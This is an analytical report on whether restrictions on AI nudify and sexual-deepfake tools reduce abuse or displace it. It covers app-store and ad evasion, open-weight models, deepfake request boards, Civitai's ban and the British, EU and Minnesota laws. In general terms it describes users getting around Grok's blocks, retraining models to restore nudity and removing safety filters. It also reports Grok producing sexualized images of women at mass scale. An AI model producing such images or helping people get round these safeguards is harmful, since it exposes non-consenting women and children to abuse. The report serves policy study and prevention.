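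Each app contacted a server that controlled whether it showed the harmless version or a generator of sexual deepfakes. Which one appeared apparently depended in part on whether the user had come from one of the network's advertisements on Facebook or Instagram. Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers changed the web content afterwards. A single check before approval isn't enough to catch such apps.

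*日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) reports that AI Forensics found records of 444 apps, but on September 11 only 27 were on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store. At most 11% were therefore available. The stores had presumably removed some of the others, and the developers may never have released the rest. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED sent it the network's domains, and Google had already removed most of the apps it hosted when WIRED contacted it.

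The number of records suggests that the developers expected to lose apps and kept replacements ready. But the apps shared website settings, which is how the researchers connected them. An app store that looked for the same connections could remove a whole network at once, forcing the developer to rebuild more than one app.

### The return of the advertisements

In January 2025, 404 Media reported that one nudify site got 90% of its traffic from Instagram ads. When Meta, which owns Instagram, removed the ads and the pages behind them, the operator created new pages with AI-generated profile pictures and then bought ads for new web addresses that led to the same site.

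Meta took stronger action that June, suing the company behind a group of nudify apps and announcing new technology to detect ads for such apps. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Meta Pledges Action After Hundreds of Nudifying App Ads Exposed* welcomed the pledge with some skepticism. Shortly before, CBS had found that ads remained on Instagram after Meta removed the ones its journalists had flagged, according to The Verge.

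The ads continued after the lawsuit. Indicator found more than 25,000 in 2025, including at least 9,156 that ran after September 10. Several groups counted them again in 2026.

| Count | Period | What it included | Ads |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Indicator | 2025 | Ads for nudify tools | More than 25,000 |
| Mantzarlis | February to early September 2026 | Ads for websites that promise to undress people | At least 11,336 |
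| The Next Web, on a Tech Transparency Project report | Published July 2026 | Nudify ads from 43 Facebook pages linked to one Chinese advertising firm | More than 7,600 |
| 林, on AI Forensics | From January 2026 | Ads that matched the disguised apps' network | More than 84,000 |

Indicator's counts average about 2,100 ads a month in 2025 and 1,600 in 2026. AI Forensics identified several times as many ads from a single network, so Indicator's counts are too incomplete to show whether the total fell. AI Forensics matched ads by features such as wording, and some of its matches may be mistaken.

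Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the 11,336 nudifier ads identified in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026), but the ads had already reached millions of users.

More than half of the ads, at least 5,909, promoted domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta described the findings as another case of criminals adapting to avoid its moderation. That may explain some of the ads, but advertisers didn't need to adapt much when Meta kept accepting ads for domains it already knew about. They could return because Meta wasn't enforcing its ban, so their return doesn't show that an enforced ban would fail.

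The disguised apps are a clearer case of a seller adapting. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) reports that Meta says it banned the operator in 2025, yet the 84,000 ads date from 2026. Meta has since acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the network. If those accounts placed all the ads, each placed about seven on average, so losing one would hardly have affected the operator.

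Advertising firms that buy space for others can make a ban harder to enforce, but they also give Meta fewer companies to deal with. GatherOne, the Chinese firm in the July report, responded by suspending new advertising accounts for nudify and face-swap services, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). Existing accounts stayed open, and the Tech Transparency Project found that accounts in the network were still advertising.

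Even a complete ban on ads would affect some services much more than others. Display advertising brought only 2.7% of visits to the ten largest sites ISD examined, while 52% came from people who went directly to the address. An established service could survive without ads, but the site that got 90% of its traffic from Instagram probably could not. If police or a hosting company shut down an established service's web address, an ad ban might also slow its return, because the operator would need another way to tell customers the new address.

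ISD found that nudify bots on Telegram often told users in advance what to do if the platform removed the bot, and some listed backups. New bots quickly replaced the ones that disappeared.

### Do the removals reduce use?

Operators' persistence shows that they still expect to make money. The disguised network could pay for tens of thousands of ads, so it presumably had enough customers to cover the cost. Traffic to Indicator's ten leading sites also held steady through Meta's lawsuit and its promise to detect ads. But there was no control group, and traffic might have grown without those measures.

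Many users may not need an app store or an ad to find a tool. In the George Mason University survey, more than half of the teenagers said they had used a nudify tool to make at least one picture of themselves or someone else, according to the Daily Herald. Thorn's survey found 2%, but it asked only about pictures of other people. Chad Steel, who led the George Mason survey and had earlier studied the blocking of searches for child abuse material, said many teenagers already know how to reach these services through websites or messaging apps.

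But a returning service may be worse for customers than the one it replaced. An app that poses as a pet-portrait tool can't describe its real purpose in the store, so people searching for a nudify app are less likely to find it, and the operator has to pay for ads to reach them. Indicator also found ads for services that appeared not to deliver the promised images. A customer who pays and gets nothing may try another service or decide that they are all frauds. The second reaction would be discouragement in Clarke and Weisburd's sense.

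Payment is another obstacle. A customer can buy credits in an app with the card already saved on his phone, while a website may ask him to trust an unknown payment firm or buy cryptocurrency. When PayPal cut off one large DDoS-for-hire service, most of its PayPal customers didn't switch to Bitcoin. Nudify sites that hide cryptocurrency behind a normal card checkout avoid much of that loss of customers.

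The removals have probably reduced casual discovery through app-store searches, since explicit searches now find little or nothing. It is unknown whether they have reduced the number of images. Store download counts don't show this, because they include people who use the apps for harmless editing and leave out those who went to a website instead.

### Which suppliers would be hardest to replace?

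Hosting was also concentrated in ISD's sample of 181 sites. Cloudflare served 104 of them and the hosting company Vercel another 28, together 73% of the sample. ISD found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator, so removing one address could leave the same business running under several others.

Although these companies are widely used, nudify operators can replace them quickly because their sites run on standard software that is easy to move to a new host. ISD therefore recommends coordinated action by several providers over one-off requests. Repeated removals by several hosts might still reduce the number of visitors to nudify sites, as the takedowns did for booters that returned, though nobody appears to have tested this.

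It is also difficult to find out who to pursue. ISD could not see the registered owner of 80% of the domains. It identified 14 companies behind the sites, but none was both registered in a single country and transparent about its ownership. One of the busiest services had registered in both England and Belize, stated that Estonian law governed its terms, and used separate companies to collect the money and run the tool.

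Payment intermediaries may be a better target than hosts. A site can replace its host with another that works the same way, but a site that loses card payments has to ask its customers to pay in an unfamiliar way. Mantzarlis found one intermediary that connected several nudify sites to PayPal, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and other payment services. If those services cut off the intermediary, every site that depended on it would lose that checkout at once. The operators could look for another intermediary, so the cutoff would work for long only if the payment companies kept checking who was behind the transactions.

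Anyone who sells through an app would find Apple and Google even harder to replace, because they control both the listing and the payment. They take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so they have records of the sales as well as a share of the money. Sales made with Telegram Stars are harder to block because people also use Stars for many lawful purchases. Apple and Google would have to either block those too or press Telegram to remove the bots.

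## Can restrictions work when models can be downloaded?

Downloadable models are the strongest argument that restrictions only displace abuse, because anyone able to run one could ignore most of the restrictions described so far. How much abuse restrictions can prevent therefore depends on how many people can run these models and how easily everyone else can get help from them.

### The marginal-risk argument

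If an equally good image model that produces nudity is free to download, blocking nudity in a new model will prevent almost no abuse, because people who want fake nudes will use the unrestricted model.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk, meaning the misuse it adds to what was already possible with closed models or older technology. This involves working out who might misuse the model and how, what risks and defenses already exist, how much risk the model adds, and how easily new defenses could deal with that added risk. By the same test, a safeguard on one model prevents only the abuse that users can't commit with another.

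Developers now use the test too. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers explain that they gave more weight than before to comparisons with existing models because a developer can do little after releasing an open-weight model. They were studying language models, but the same reasoning applies to image models.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models had added "considerable marginal risk" of fake nudes, because a skilled user could adapt a model to one person and then share it with people without that skill. They thought it was too late to stop the spread of the general models, many of which run on a laptop or phone, but they considered it feasible to crack down on the distribution of models tailored to make intimate images.

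The argument can also mislead when many developers use it in turn. If ten successive releases each make abuse 5% more common, every developer can call its own contribution small, yet abuse will have grown by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends first deciding how much risk is tolerable. A claim that a safeguard would achieve nothing may also be untested. Most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

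Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, reply to the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They cite research on piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although fake nudes have no legal substitute for users to switch to. More relevant is their point that many offenders are teenagers with little technical ability, because a downloadable model is less available to those who can't install it.

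### What people make with downloaded models

The best evidence on which models people use comes from 4chan's adult request board, where posts rose after May 2025. *From Celebrities to Anyone* collected 80,366 posts from the board between January 27 and March 8, 2026, and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes (15,902 images and 8,203 videos) with the help of detection software.

They then used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each one. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. Among the videos, it attributed 66.5% to Wan, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 7.3% to Hunyuan. All of these are open-weight. If the detector was right, open-weight models made at least 57.7% of the fully synthetic images and 73.8% of the videos.

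The figures leave out 2,363 photographs in which the software replaced only the clothing, because the detector can't reliably trace those. A detector also can't distinguish images made by running the model at home from images made on a nudify website built on it, and a hosting or payment company could still act against such a website. The share of images from open-weight models is therefore larger than the share beyond anyone's control.

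People who weren't celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the deepfakes. The exact figure is uncertain because the software that distinguished them from celebrities was right about 88% of the time in a test on 100 images. But three-quarters of requests were also for people who weren't famous.

Newer methods help explain this. Training a LoRA takes about twenty photographs, which are easier to find of an actress than of a coworker. Users can now alter or animate a single picture instead. Stable Diffusion XL, which has many published celebrity LoRAs, was used for 36.4% of the synthetic celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others. Famous women were the subjects of 98.6% of the sexual LoRAs of particular people that board members shared. Deleting published LoRAs would therefore help celebrities more than the ordinary women who are now most of the targets.

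### Asking someone who has the skill

A user who can't run a model can ask someone who can. The researchers counted 16,876 requests on the 4chan board and matched 22.6% of them to a response, far more than the 0.4% that Medeiros and colleagues found elsewhere on the site.

Much of the gap may come from how the two groups counted. Medeiros and colleagues looked for direct replies to a request, while the newer study counted a request as answered if any sexual deepfake in the same thread showed the same face. It misses people whose faces are unclear, so the researchers think the true rate is higher. But it may also count a request as answered when someone made the image for another user, especially if several people ask for the same celebrity. The settings also differ, since people come to this board specifically to make requests. Asking a stranger is therefore a better substitute than it seemed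 from the lower figure, though it still fails about three times in four.

Users can improve their chances of getting an image by making more requests. If each request had an independent 22.6% chance of success, someone who made five would have a 72% chance of getting at least one image. In practice the requests aren't independent, because the people who fill them choose whom to depict. Some accept only certain ages, ethnicities or body types, so a user may fail five times for the same reason.

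A user who requests a fake on a board also has to wait and to post in public. He usually uploads the woman's photograph for strangers to see, and some providers favor requests that include her name and her relationship to him. A fake made this way can harm her more than one that stays on his phone. When a chatbot's refusal sends him to the board, the displacement may be malign even if no one makes him the fake, because he has already exposed her.

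The researchers found that 61 people posted 4,981 deepfakes, or 21% of the total. Each of them used a name and posted at least five, and one posted 780, about 19 a day. Because 91% of posts on the board are anonymous, nobody can tell whether a few people also posted much of the rest.

These providers also seem to attract requests. The five busiest threads all belonged to them, and requests peaked when the most active provider opened new threads. Removing a few providers might reduce demand as well as supply, although the researchers observed only the timing and couldn't test this. Some advertised paid commissions elsewhere, so they would have a reason to return after being removed.

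Providers can also lead people who request images to start making their own. Seventeen of the 61 gave technical advice. In the study by Medeiros and colleagues, 71 named users began posting images after taking part in some other way, and 40 of them had previously interacted with someone who shared instructions or tools. This suggests that teaching matters, but the study doesn't report how many users had the same contact and never made anything. Active members may be more likely both to encounter people who teach and to start making images.

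Even so, the board produced very little compared with Grok. It produced 24,105 deepfakes, or about 590 a day, in a period that began two weeks after X's second restriction. Grok's output of sexualized images of women had fallen by roughly 180,000 a day. If every deepfake on the board had come from a displaced Grok user, the board would have offset about 0.3% of that fall. Other forums and private groups would add to this, as would people who make images at home and never share them. But the strangers who fill requests on this board could have served only a tiny fraction of the people who had used Grok.

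### Civitai's ban and the copies

Model repositories also help less skilled users, because someone else has already adapted the model. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which users downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Some depicted people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also examined a separate set of 2,083 models of real people from Civitai and Hugging Face, a much larger repository for AI models of every kind, and found that 96% depicted women.

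As on 4chan, production was uneven. Civitai's celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of these had uploaded only one model, while one account had uploaded 975.

Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, but it allowed models of them as long as the example pictures weren't sexual. It also let users offer rewards for images they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a notice on some of these requests stating that only work-safe images of the person were allowed. The notice also offered that person a way to have the request removed, but they could use it only if they knew the request existed.

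Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulation. Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting by 404 Media that some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

The 5,000 re-uploads were a large increase for Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 such models there in December 2024, although they had searched only two model families and left out rarely used models. But 5,000 is only about 15% of the number they had counted on Civitai. The copied models would account for more than 15% of the use if they were the most popular ones, which they may have been. Other copies also went elsewhere.

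In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) traced some of those other copies by searching eight repositories for models advertised for uses that the major repositories prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947. Most were for sexual images, but only 935 were models of real people. The 935 can't be compared with the 34,439 from 2024 to measure the ban's effect, because they searched for a limited set of keywords instead of collecting every model with a celebrity tag.

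Wang and colleagues found that an archive site took in a large batch of Civitai's models on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai announced stricter content rules and before it banned likenesses. They call this a migration, but the number of new prohibited models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. People may instead have been backing up models in case they were removed, while continuing to use Civitai.

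Backups kept some deleted models available. Of the 8,318 models that Wang and colleagues found through the archive, 997 had disappeared from Civitai but could still be downloaded. The 4chan researchers report that 63% of the sexual models that board members shared through one archive had been deleted from their original host at least once. Neither figure shows how likely a deleted model is to survive, because both samples include only models that were still available.

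No study appears to have measured how many images people made with these models before and after the ban. The nearest evidence is that mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources rose on 4chan in July and August 2025, which Medeiros and colleagues suggest may be displacement. Their data begin on June 9, after the ban, so they can't show whether mentions were higher than before the ban. People may also talk more about a tool when it becomes harder to find. One user complained in July that members had to make new LoRAs privately since the ban, and that he couldn't find any for two celebrities. The ban evidently inconvenienced him, but it also gave others a reason to make replacements.

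Like repositories, companies that run models on their own computers for customers can still restrict access, because they can refuse to run a model even if its files remain available elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found two such companies offering 3,930 of the prohibited models, which customers could use without downloading anything.

### Removing nudity before release

A developer has the most control before it publishes a model. It can filter sexual images out of the training data so that the model never learns to produce them well. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, tried this in November 2022 but appears to have later reversed course. Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of the company's models by searching Civitai for sexual content. Their counts include pictures of fictional people, so they measure sexual use in general, not just deepfakes.

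| Version | First released | Nudity in training data | Search results for sexual images | Sexual models | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | Largely unfiltered | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | Filtered out | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

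The drop from more than 179,000 results to 128 partly reflects the second version's general unpopularity, as hardly anyone adapted it for any purpose. The last two columns imply about 76,000 non-sexual models for the first version and only 930 for the second. Sexual models became about 200 times rarer and other models about 80 times rarer, so sexual use fell by about 60% relative to other uses. That is still a large reduction, and the filter may have caused some of the unpopularity, since users complained that the new version was bad at nudity, though they also complained about how it handled celebrities and artists' styles.

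People who wanted sexual images could keep using the first version, which was still available. Filtering therefore changed what the new model could do but probably did little to reduce the total number of sexual deepfakes. This is the result to expect from the marginal-risk argument when an unfiltered model of similar quality already exists.

The result might have been different if Stability AI had also filtered Stable Diffusion XL. People making deepfakes would have had to choose between using older, less capable models and retraining the new one. Stable Diffusion XL's large share of the celebrity images on 4chan suggests that they valued the improvement. A safeguard should prevent more abuse when the model it protects is clearly better than other downloadable models, and less once other developers catch up.

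Video was such an opportunity because Wan was used to make about nine times as many of the videos on the 4chan board as the next most common model. Better protection in that one model might have made video deepfakes considerably harder to produce, at least for a time. Alibaba reported filtering sexual content from Wan's training data, but it described the process in a single sentence, and people adapted the model anyway. With so little detail, we can conclude only that this particular filter didn't prevent the abuse.

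Kamachee and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models, including Wan, and wrote to all the developers. None of the reports mentioned testing whether users could retrain the model to produce sexual content. This test matters most for a downloaded model because enough retraining can restore what a filter removed. Researchers are working on models that resist such retraining, and one experimental method withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones.

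A separate filter that checks finished pictures offers much less protection, because a user can delete it. Of the 1,141 complete models in Wang and colleagues' collection, only 45 came with a widely available safety filter, and eight of those included instructions for turning it off.

Training-data filters and repository bans work best together. Most casual users would never retrain a filtered model, but once one skilled person does so and publishes the result, everyone else only has to find the file. Filters make the retraining harder, and repository bans make the file harder to find.

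### AI-generated child abuse images

In January 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, reported that it had found 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of such abuse in 2025 than in 2024. A percentage that large requires a tiny starting number, such as a rise from 13 videos to about 3,440. Kamachee and colleagues, who quote the figure, connect the rise to improvements in video models. The timing fits, but the percentage doesn't show which models offenders used, and some of the rise could reflect better detection.

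Kamachee and colleagues also cite the foundation's 2023 research to support their view that open-weight models are a key driver of this material. Offenders have an obvious reason to prefer these models, since no company can report what they generate on a home computer. Yet many people still try hosted tools, whose owners can refuse and report them, even though the crime carries severe penalties and downloadable models are available. Medeiros and colleagues cite more than 30,000 reports in 2025 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse, about users who tried to generate child abuse material from uploaded pictures or written prompts. Most of those reports presumably came from companies that could see the attempts.

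Repositories have also enforced their rules about depicting children more strictly than those about adults. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse material and removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic children, but found tens of thousands of models of adult celebrities in the same search. Across the eight repositories, Wang and colleagues found 1,105 models advertised as producing sexual content involving minors, but their definition didn't require the images to be photorealistic. The contrast on Civitai suggests that a repository can keep one kind of model scarce on its own site by checking uploads, even though it can't delete the copies people already have.

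## Can a restriction reduce abuse beyond the route it blocks?

Most research on restricted image tools has looked for abuse that moved elsewhere. Much less has looked for diffusion of benefits, in which a restriction also reduces abuse it doesn't directly block, although studies of street crime found this about as often as displacement. Some companies have gone further than a rule required, but there is no good evidence yet that users of one tool gave up because another was banned. Several governments have passed laws that cover many routes at once, so the laws' success depends less on diffusion. The main ones took effect only between late June and early December 2026.

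### Users who think a ban covers more than it does

Cameras on five buses reduced vandalism across a fleet of 80 because children didn't know which buses had them. A man who hears that nudify apps are now illegal might likewise assume that the police can trace anyone who uses an image tool. The new bans mainly target suppliers, so his mistaken belief would reduce abuse that the bans don't reach.

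The available evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that restrictions don't reduce abuse beyond the route they block. Posts on deepfake forums rose after the US House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and many members of the 4chan and Reddit communities that Medeiros and colleagues studied knew about the rules and were unconcerned. But forum members share information, so they are the least likely to overestimate the risk a law poses to them. A teenager who has tried one app and knows nobody else who uses it could be much easier to deter.

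In July 2026 xAI began suing users who, it alleges, got around Grok's blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Publicity about vandals the cameras had caught seems to have helped on the buses. These lawsuits could similarly deter users of other tools, or they could lead people to avoid companies that know their names.

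Minnesota may offer a test. Its ban on nudify tools took effect on August 1, 2026, and an appeals court suspended it on October 2. If people there overestimated the ban, their visits to anonymous foreign sites that ignored it should have fallen in August and September compared with visits from neighboring states. But two months of data from one state might be too little to detect a modest fall.

### Companies that act before they have to

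Civitai's ban on AI models of real people is the best example of a company going further than a coming law required, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers images, not models. But payment companies were also putting pressure on Civitai.

The app stores are a less certain case. In November 2025, Offlimits, a Dutch organization that works against online abuse, searched for apps made specifically for nudifying and found none. It concluded that Apple and Google had apparently banned them successfully. Two months later, the Tech Transparency Project identified dozens of apps that could nudify images, so Offlimits' empty search was poor evidence that the stores had dealt with the problem.

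Nudify apps were again easy to find in March 2026 but had disappeared from the same searches by June. The stores may have acted in anticipation of a British law against nudify tools, which passed on April 29 and took effect on June 29. They may also have been responding to bad publicity. The reason for Apple's new rules in October is also unclear, because they came seven weeks before a European ban but just after investigators had asked Apple for comment.

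X clearly did not become more careful. The British government announced its plan to outlaw nudify apps on December 18, 2025, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025) reports. Within a week, X had added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, and days later users began undressing women with Grok on a mass scale. X may not have thought of Grok as a nudify app, but the same reasoning would limit how much other companies learn from a ban on nudify apps.

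### Services that leave a country

In September 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, formally warned a British company that people were using its nudify services to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The company could be fined up to A$49.5 million. In November the regulator announced that the company had withdrawn the services from Australia, where they had been getting about 100,000 visitors a month.

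This is diffusion in one respect, since the warning concerned images of children but the withdrawal also stopped Australians from using those services on pictures of adults. It did nothing for people elsewhere, and the regulator's announcement doesn't cover what the Australian visitors did next.

In Britain, sites that host pornography have had to check visitors' ages since July 2025. That November the regulator, Ofcom, fined Itai Tech, the operator of a nudify site, £50,000 for having no effective age check. The company blocked British visitors, so a rule meant to protect children also cut off adults' access to the site.

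The £50,000 fine was small for this industry. Mantzarlis's upper estimate of $36 million a year for 85 sites averages about $424,000 each, so the fine would be roughly two months' revenue for an average site. An operator who expects to be fined only once might treat it as a business cost.

Few others seem to have left. ISD found that 163 of its 181 nudify websites were reachable from the UK on April 1, 2026. The other 18 may have blocked British visitors, closed or been offline that day, so at most 10% had withdrawn. Few of the rest had complied. Only two verified that users were adults, while 61 asked them to click a button and 100 did nothing. Some of the sites are general editing tools that may not have needed age checks, but most operators still don't seem to have been worried about Ofcom.

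ISD made its count almost three months before supplying nudify tools became an offense in Britain. The count can therefore serve as a baseline for that law, but not as evidence that the law failed.

### Visitors who return through a VPN

A blocked visitor can get back in with a VPN, but while most nudify sites remain open, switching to another site is easier. VPNs matter more once many sites have left.

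National traffic figures would be misleading if sites blocked a country's visitors, because visits through foreign VPN servers would be counted elsewhere. About 3.1 million of the 161 million visits to the ten largest sites in ISD's analysis between December and February appeared to come from the UK. If all ten blocked British visitors and half of those visits continued through VPNs, recorded British traffic would fall to almost zero, which would look like complete success. Recorded traffic from other countries would rise by about 1.6 million visits, or 1%, which would be easy to miss.

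The rise would be easier to see if most of the displaced visits came through one small country. Researchers could also look at VPN downloads in Britain, but age checks on pornography sites had already given people another reason to use a VPN.

Reports from victims avoid this problem because they include images from any tool or country. Young people in the UK can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a helpline run by the Internet Watch Foundation and the counseling service Childline. Between January and September 2025, it confirmed 846 reports. In 161 of them (19%), the young person said that someone had manipulated some or all of the images.

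With numbers that small, comparing two nine-month periods would reliably show only a change of about a fifth or more. The count also includes ordinary photo editing, and it would rise if more children learned about the helpline. The count is still a better guide to the net effect than visits to any one group of websites.

### Laws against the tools themselves

The table compares section 99 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, and the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*.

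| | England and Wales | European Union | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a generator of fake intimate images | Companies that put such a system on the market, and those that use one for this purpose | Anyone who controls a service that lets users nudify a picture |
| Way to comply | Take all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | Obtain consent, or for general tools, have adequate safeguards | Prevent nudifying, or require substantial technical or artistic skill |
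| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $500,000 for each access, download or use |
| Start | June 29, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | August 1, 2026 |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | In force for a few days | Suspended on October 2 |

The British offense covers the most routes. It applies to a "thing" that a reasonable person would consider to be for making fake intimate images, so an operator can't avoid liability by describing it as something else. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which seems broad enough to cover a LoRA. Because the offense includes making and adapting, it could apply to someone who trains a LoRA at home and never shares it.

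It also puts pressure on companies that host other people's files. A company that stores a generator for a customer is exempt until it learns what the file is, and then it must promptly remove the file or disable access to it. Anyone could therefore trigger this duty by notifying a model repository or hosting company. Since Cloudflare and Vercel served 73% of ISD's sites, a few well-documented notices could affect much of the market, at least until the operators moved.

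The offense covers what British companies do abroad. The owner of one of the ten nudify sites that Offlimits tested was registered in England and ran an almost identical second site. If such a company stops serving Britain but keeps serving other countries, prosecutors can still charge it, so the British law could protect people in countries that don't have a similar one. The company could try to avoid this by registering in another country.

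The European ban covers ordinary image tools as well as nudify services. A provider violates the ban if sexual deepfakes are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban could apply to the 109 face-swap apps that failed all four of Daffalla and colleagues' tests, even though none of those apps was presented as a nudify app.

The ban is less strict for downloadable models. Under the regulation's introductory text, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". Retraining a model to restore its ability to generate nudity would probably count as significant modification, so a developer might comply by filtering the training data, even if a skilled user could later reverse the effect. The AI Act also doesn't apply to people who use a system for personal, non-professional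 purposes, so a man who runs a model at home for himself would fall under national criminal law instead.

Minnesota's law also bans advertising or promoting nudify tools. Links from other websites, display advertisements and social media together brought 22% of visits to ISD's ten largest sites. YouTube sent them 1.8 million visits in three months, and ISD easily found videos there promoting nudify apps and discount codes. A promotion ban could reduce those visits, but not the half of all visits that come directly from people who already know the address.

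None of the three laws has been in force long enough for anyone to measure its effect on the number of images. Each covers routes that are close substitutes, and the piracy cases suggest that a broad measure works better than a narrow one in that situation. If fewer people make sexual deepfakes with the tools these laws cover, that will be a direct effect. There will be diffusion only if abuse also falls where the laws don't apply.

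### Does a ban catch lawful images?

xAI sued Minnesota in July, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech. One of its complaints, which Coleman (2026), in *Musk's X.AI Sues to Stop Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban*, highlights, is that a forbidden image need not be sexual or even suggestive.

The ban's wording partly supports this objection. It uses the definition of intimate parts in Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh, so a shop's virtual fitting room that turns a customer's trousers into shorts could break the law. The ban also has no exception for consent, so it applies to adult performers who want to undress pictures of themselves, as some did with Grok.

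The state replies that the law is narrowly tailored, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban* (2026). The law covers only images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part is the real person's, so it would exclude cartoons but not the shorts.

The courts haven't settled the question. On September 4, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The appeals court then suspended enforcement in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, although xAI had asked the lower court only to stop the state from enforcing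 it against xAI.

The European Union dealt with many of these objections in the text of its ban. The ban allows images made with the explicit consent of the person shown, and it doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, virtual fitting rooms that don't expose intimate parts, or medical uses.

A narrower ban also leaves more of the abuse lawful. The European rule covers realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, so most pictures of women in bikinis fall outside it. The rule is sometimes called the "Grok amendment", even though users typically asked Grok for bikini pictures in early January, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

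Operators could adapt to this limit without changing much. When Offlimits asked one website for nudity, the site returned an error, but it did produce lingerie and bikini pictures. If other services did the same, the displacement might be benign, because fewer victims would find realistic nude images of themselves. The change would help a woman much less if the purpose was to humiliate her in front of people who know her.

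### Artists and researchers

A developer may remove a model's ability to draw nudes because it can't tell whether the person in a picture is real, which also takes that ability away from artists who want it. When Stability AI filtered nudity from its second Stable Diffusion model, users complained that the model had become worse. Large penalties make developers more likely to remove the ability. At $500,000 for each use in Minnesota, penalties for 1,060 uses would total $530 million, as much as SpaceX set aside for all its legal liabilities over Grok.

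The European ban doesn't require developers to go that far. It allows nudes of people who aren't identifiable and lets developers choose other safeguards, such as checking finished images and responding to reports. A hosted service can combine these and still serve artists. The developer of a model that users download has fewer options once they have the files, so any loss to artists is likely to be greater with downloadable models.

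The British offense also creates a problem for researchers, because it includes adapting a tool, and testing whether users could retrain a model to make sexual deepfakes requires retraining it. The Act has defenses for preventing or investigating crime and for work done for Ofcom, but none for research in general. A careful researcher could argue that testing safeguards prevents crime, or that keeping the model private was a reasonable step, but some universities may not want to rely on arguments that no court has considered. The European regulation's introduction expressly mentions testing whether a system complies only for images of child abuse, and even then such testing depends on national law.

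### Does enforcement reach only companies that already comply?

Offlimits argued that nudify websites were already breaking Dutch criminal law and European rules on privacy and online services. None of the ten sites it tested checked whether the person in the photo had consented. The Dutch justice minister had said in June 2025 that there was no reason to tighten the law. Another law may change little if operators already ignore several. In addition, 80% of the domains in ISD's sample had no visible owner for a regulator to fine.

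Restricting only cooperative companies could make the remaining abuse worse. Offlimits tested sites with AI-generated pictures of fictional people, two of whom looked about 14 and six years old. A few sites refused the pictures of children, but most produced nudes from them. A user who moves to one of those sites from a mainstream chatbot no longer faces a safeguard that protects children, and the operator is unlikely to report him.

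However, cooperative companies also control some of the largest routes. In early January, X made far more public sexualized images than the leading nudify sites that researchers compared it with, and X is an established company with a known address, revenue and lawyers. Most of the companies that host nudify sites, list their apps, carry their advertisements and process their payments can also be identified. A law that applies to these companies can make it harder for users to find or pay an anonymous operator, even if nobody identifies him.

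Governments also have to be ready to enforce these laws. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the new ban, The Brussels Times reports. Belgium had chosen a likely regulator and set aside money, but its parliament had not yet scheduled a vote on the law that would give the regulator its powers.
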